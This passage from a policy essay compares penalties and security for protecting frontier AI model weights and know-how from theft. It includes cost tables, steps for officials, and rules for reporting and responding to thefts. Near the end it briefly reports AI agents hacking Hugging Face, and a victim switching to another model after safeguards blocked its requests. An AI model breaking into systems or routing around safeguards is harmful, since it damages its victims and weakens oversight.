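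A distiller with many false accounts is like a chop shop. If a hidden check has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing any one account, a distiller with 500 accounts has a 99 per cent chance of losing at least one, and investigators can look for others linked to it. A spy who steals one file from one developer is more like someone who steals a single car. A hidden measure is unlikely to catch that spy unless nearly every developer has it. It also cannot recover the file, whereas police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars with Lojack.

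The same device had a different effect on other owners in Mexico, where thieves knew which cars had it. Ford installed it in certain models in four states and advertised this. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, found from insurers' records that the risk of theft fell by 48 per cent for the protected cars. That prevented about 119 thefts a year, but thieves took about 22 more cars of the same models in states without the programme, which offset 18 per cent of the reduction. The estimate is uncertain, and Gonzalez-Navarro's 2008 draft, *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that most of the prevented thefts moved elsewhere.

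Publishing each AI developer's security level could likewise show thieves which developers are easier to steal from. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that society can still gain when thieves turn to other victims, because the people whom crime would hurt most tend to protect themselves most. If the developer with the most dangerous model has the best security, a thief who settles for a weaker model does less harm. But society gains nothing if the thief gets an equally good model from a competitor with weaker security. A government can limit this risk by requiring the same minimum security of every developer near the frontier and letting each keep its extra detection measures secret.

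### How each makes the other more useful

Suppose penalties alone would reduce attempted thefts by 30 per cent, and security alone would reduce the success rate of attempts by 20 per cent. Together they would prevent 44 per cent of thefts, not 50 per cent, because each would reduce only the thefts that the other had not prevented. They would be complements only if together they prevented more than 50 per cent, which would require security to raise the deterrent effect of penalties from 30 per cent to more than 37.5 per cent.

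Monitoring could plausibly do that for insiders. In the earlier example, doubling the rate of detection raised a thief's chance of punishment from 14 to 29 per cent. Logs and marked files also help prosecutors prove who took what and when. American law requires reasonable protection of a trade secret, so the penalty applies only if some security was already in place.

Penalties can help security staff in return by discouraging casual thieves. If a developer has 100 suspicious incidents a month, two of them caused by a foreign state, and can investigate only 20, chosen at random, any given incident has a 20 per cent chance of being investigated. If the threat of prison prevents half of the other 98, that chance rises to 39 per cent.

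How well penalties deter distillation depends almost entirely on detection. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (Sen, Wu and Ziani, 2026) models a developer and a rival that distils its model. If the chance of detection rises with the amount of distillation, a large enough penalty always stops the rival from distilling at all. But in one version of the model, that penalty must be at least the value of the whole market at the developer's price, divided by the chance of detecting the smallest amount of distillation. If that chance is 10 per cent, the penalty must be at least ten times the value of the market, and if it is 1 per cent, at least 100 times.

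Sen and colleagues also assume that a regulator can force a guilty rival out of the market. American regulators cannot do that to a Chinese company that gives its weights away. Where nobody can detect distillation, Sen and colleagues suggest that the developer sell a smaller, cheaper version of its own model to undercut the rival. Users may do better that way, because a penalty that removes the rival leaves the developer free to charge more.

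### How each can weaken the other

A developer that expects the police to deter thieves has less reason to protect itself. In the earlier example of cheap security, the developer spent $74 million and left a 3.7 per cent chance of theft. If tougher enforcement halved the number of attempts, a developer counting only its own loss would do best to cut its security spending to $23 million, which would bring the chance of theft back up to 3.7 per cent.

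In that model, the developer spends on security until the remaining risk falls to the same level, however many attempts there are, so enforcement saved the developer $51 million without making anyone else safer. If the law had required the developer to keep spending $74 million, the chance of theft would have fallen to 1.8 per cent.

One way to stop victims from relying on the police is to give careless ones less protection. Under the rule that Benshahar and Harel (1995) call "contributory fault" in *Blaming the Victim*, an offender would get a shorter sentence if the victim had taken too little care, which would give victims a reason to take the right amount. *Efficiency and Fairness in Criminal Law* adds that such a rule would be fairer, because careless victims would no longer use up more public protection than careful ones. The American requirement of reasonable measures already works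 a little like this.

The idea works poorly for AI when most of the loss falls on people other than the developer. If a developer leaves a dangerous model unguarded, a lighter sentence for the thief reduces protection for the public, even though the public wasn't careless. A government can instead punish the thief in full and fine the developer separately.

A government can also set a minimum level of security. Simon Field, of the research unit at Britain's Home Office, argued for doing this with cars. He estimated that theft cost about $45 a car each year in the United States in 1985, enough to justify a few hundred dollars of built-in security. But owners had little reason to pay for it, because insurers and taxpayers bore most of the cost of theft.

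Better protection for one target can also push thieves towards another. A state that cannot copy a model's weights may recruit an engineer who knows how to train the next one, or collect the model's outputs. The substitute is usually worth less to the thief, so the protection often still helps, but an official who counts only attempts to steal weights will overestimate the benefit.

### A worked allocation

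Suppose a country has one frontier developer and can spend an extra $100 million a year on either enforcement or security. Enforcement reduces the number of theft attempts, and security reduces the chance that each attempt succeeds. The figures in the table are invented, except for the effect of security on states, which comes from the earlier example of expensive security.

| Thief | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss from each theft | Expected yearly loss | Saved by enforcement | Saved by security |
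|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider acting for gain | 3 | 50% | $100 million | $150 million | $45 million (30% fewer attempts) | $30 million (20% less success) |
| Rival company | 1 | 40% | $200 million | $80 million | $20 million (25%) | $8 million (10%) |
| State intelligence service | 0.5 | 20% | $5 billion | $500 million | $10 million (2%) | $60 million (12%) |
| Criminal group | 4 | 5% | $200 million | $40 million | $4 million (10%) | $20 million (50%) |
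| Total | | | | $770 million | $79 million | $118 million |

Enforcement works better than security against insiders and rival companies, whom courts can often reach, but worse against states and criminals. Security works better overall, but only because a theft by a state does so much damage.

The ranking changes if either of two assumptions about states changes.

| Assumption | Saved by enforcement | Saved by security |
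|---|---|---|
| As in the first table | $79 million | $118 million |
| A theft by a state costs $500 million, not $5 billion | $70 million | $64 million |
| Enforcement reduces state attempts by 15%, not 2% | $144 million | $118 million |

Enforcement becomes the better choice if a theft by a state costs less than about $1.1 billion. That could happen if open models nearly matched the developer's best. The same is true if enforcement reduces state attempts by more than about 10 per cent. Prosecuting individual hackers is unlikely to do that, but a believable threat of trade restrictions might.

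Displacement can change the ranking too. The security spending prevents 0.012 thefts a year by states, or about one every 83 years, each costing $5 billion. If the state always steals know-how worth $1 billion instead, the saving from preventing these thefts falls from $60 million to $48 million, and security still ranks above enforcement. If the state always stole an equally good model from a second developer in the country instead, that saving would disappear. The total for security would then be $58 million, less than for enforcement.

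The table compares only the next $100 million of spending. Further spending on either penalties or security would probably do less, because officials would already have bought the cheapest measures, so they should usually split a large budget between the two.

### Whether security must come first for weights

Many people think that, for model weights, security has to come before penalties because nobody can recall a stolen copy. This argument depends on several premises, some stronger than others.

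Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model unless police catch the thief before the file has gone anywhere else, which is rare. But the copy will lose its value within months if open models keep catching up as quickly as they have lately.

*The thief can make full use of it.* This depends on how many chips the thief has. *DeepSeek's boss just made the case for export controls* (Transformer) reports that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors in July 2026, in leaked remarks, that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Such a shortage would limit commercial use of a stolen model much more than use by an intelligence service, so the premise holds for the most dangerous uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that thieves would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that lead developers to release models carefully.

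The threat of punishment can deter a theft before it happens, and police can arrest someone for an attempt or a conspiracy while the weights are still in the building. The objection that penalties come too late is true only of thieves who do not fear the penalty.

Security would probably stop most criminals from stealing models and know-how, but perhaps not the most capable states, and the strongest protections may take years to build. Putting security first leaves a gap in protection where it cannot be ready in time.

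Security should come before penalties for model weights mainly because the thieves who could do the most damage with them are the ones penalties are least likely to reach. This reasoning does not apply to know-how that insiders take for their own gain. The irreversibility of a theft is not enough on its own to put security first. It makes prevention more important than recovery, but penalties also prevent theft, by deterring it. Murder is irreversible too, and governments rely mainly on police and courts to prevent it, not on bodyguards.

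### The case for putting penalties first

The best argument for penalties is that one threat can protect every developer. If a government convinces foreign companies that they will lose access to chips or customers for using stolen technology, it protects start-ups with careless security as well as the market leader. Each developer has to buy its own security, and a thief needs to find only one that hasn't. Penalties also give thieves no reason to switch targets, because the same penalty applies whichever developer they steal from.

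Penalties can also start sooner, since officials can announce a policy in weeks, while a shielded data centre takes years to build. Penalties do not slow research as strict compartmentalisation does, and they are among the few tools that can help protect the knowledge engineers carry in their heads.

Gekker and colleagues argue that the United States has not used these advantages. Most frontier models belong to private companies, and the government has never said clearly what it would do if another state stole one. They recommend a detailed, largely classified internal policy that sets out possible responses, and a shorter, less specific public statement. They think such a policy would need no new technology and would be more believable if the government adopted it before a major theft.

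A penalty also has to take away what the thief gained. *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training* (2026) makes this point about companies that train models on data they had no right to use. If the only remedy is to delete the data, the company keeps the model trained on it. The paper cites a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo company Everalbum delete models as well. A court could similarly order a domestic rival to delete a model built with stolen know-how, which would remove the gain from the theft on top of any other penalty.

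The main weakness of putting penalties first is that officials have to know whom to punish. Gekker and colleagues say the US government usually identifies who carried out a major cyberattack, but has more trouble proving it in public. Attribution may become harder still. Uren describes an April 2026 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its allies that most China-linked hackers now hide behind networks of hijacked home routers and other devices. Several hacking groups may use the same network, so tracing an attack to it does not show which group was responsible.

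A public threat could also backfire. A government that threatens sanctions over the theft of certain models shows other states which models are worth stealing. If it does not carry out the threat after the first theft, other thieves will be less afraid than before.

### An order of work for an official

An official starting from nothing could take the decisions in this order:

1. List the models and know-how worth protecting, and estimate how long each will stay ahead of what anyone can download. Anything that has already lost its lead needs no special protection.
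2. For each kind of thief, write down a range for the number of attempts, the chance of success and the loss, including the loss to others. Mark which thieves, and which companies that would use the stolen technology, have people, property or trade within reach.
3. Set a minimum level of security for every developer near the frontier before strengthening enforcement. Otherwise developers may respond to better policing by spending less.
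4. Pay next for measures that serve both purposes, such as access logs that nobody can alter, marked documents and people to read the alerts.
5. Decide in advance which penalties would follow which thefts, who has the authority to impose them and how much evidence they need. Aim them at whoever gains from the theft, not only at the person who carried it out.
6. Compare the next sum of money in each use, as in the worked allocation. If a plausible change in one assumption reverses the ranking, split the money and try to find out more about that assumption.
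7. Repeat the exercise at least twice a year, because both open models and hacking tools improve quickly.

The official should not make the whole budget depend on the estimate for the most capable states, which is the largest and least certain number in the calculation. Logs, two-person approval and quick investigation are worth having under nearly the whole range of estimates.

### Rules for reporting thefts

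Neither penalties nor security can improve much if victims don't report thefts. A developer that reports one may face a fine for poor security, angry investors and questions from customers. Suppose these would cost it $50 million, and a theft it hides has a 20 per cent chance of coming out anyway. Hiding the theft then costs $10 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the government would have to fine developers an extra $200 million or more for hiding a theft, far above the maximum in California or New York.

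It would be easier to make reporting cheaper. If developers could report in confidence without being fined for what they reported, and so lost only $15 million by doing so, an extra fine of just over $25 million for hiding a theft would be enough. A reporting law could do this in the following way:

- Developers report any unauthorised copying of unreleased weights or other listed secrets within a few days, whether or not anyone has come to harm.
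- The report goes to an agency that neither regulates the developer nor buys from it, and the agency keeps it confidential.
- Regulators may not use the report to fine the developer. They may still fine it for weaknesses that their own inspectors find.
- Hiding a theft carries a much larger fine than having weak security.
- The agency warns other developers about the method of attack without naming the victim.

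Developers should also get something useful in return. If the agency can tell a developer who broke in and whom else they have attacked, the developer has a practical reason to contact it. Developers cannot see the classified intelligence that governments hold about hackers. The Cipher Brief proposes briefings modelled on those the US government gives to operators of critical infrastructure, and a centre through which AI companies would share warnings with each other.

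The protection for those who report could let a careless developer escape a fine, which makes regular inspections more important. The protection is probably still worthwhile, since one prompt report may let several other developers find the same intruder.

### What to do when someone finds a theft

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked incident response plans third for cost-effectiveness. Writing a plan in advance costs little and avoids having to start planning in the first few hours of an incident.

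A developer should first stop any copying still in progress, because a thief with only part of a file may not be able to run the model. It should cancel the passwords and keys the thief used, look for other ways in, and save the logs before anyone restarts or wipes a machine. If it suspects an employee, it should call the police before questioning them. Google spoke to Linwei Ding first, and he later moved the stolen files to his own computer.

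Within the first day or two, the developer should tell the reporting agency what was stolen and whether the thief could use it. The agency can then warn other developers, and police can watch airports and ask foreign governments to preserve evidence.

If a model's weights have been stolen, the most useful step may be to reduce the harm they can do. The developer still has the model, so it can look for the software flaws an attacker would find with the stolen copy and help the owners of important systems fix them first. It should also test what the model can do without its safeguards, since the thief will probably remove them.

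Investigators may need AI tools and should arrange access to them beforehand. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with proprietary AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked its requests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead. Developers could approve trusted investigators in advance so that victims do not lose time to blocked requests.

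Officials should decide on sanctions or export restrictions within weeks, while the stolen model is still valuable. Criminal charges can follow more slowly. The government may sometimes have to choose between punishing a company quickly and protecting the source that identified it, and the policy should specify who makes that choice.

### Signs that the balance is wrong

No single statistic shows whether a country has the right mix, but some patterns should prompt an official to look again.

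| What officials see | What may be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Most thefts come to light through outside tips | Too little monitoring | Whether test thefts by a red team set off alarms |
| Developers cut security budgets after penalties rise | They are relying on enforcement | Whether the minimum level of security is high enough |
| Attempts on weights fall while suspicious hiring or distillation rises | Thieves have changed targets | Losses of all kinds, not only weights |
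| Reports stop, but intelligence agencies still see stolen material abroad | Victims are hiding thefts | What reporting costs a developer |
| Honest researchers leave or refuse to join | Investigations or vetting are too broad | How many cases collapse, and whom they involved |
| Many individuals go to prison, but the companies that hired them keep their products | Penalties miss those who gain | Whether courts or officials can reach the product |
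| Attacks move to smaller developers | Security is uneven | How the least protected developer near the frontier compares with the best |

Each pattern has other possible explanations. Researchers may leave for better pay, and a developer may cut its security budget because it has finished an expensive building. Officials can learn more by running planned tests. For example, they could ask a red team to copy a harmless decoy file from each developer every few months and record how long each developer takes to notice. This would measure detection in a way that does not depend on how many real thieves try.
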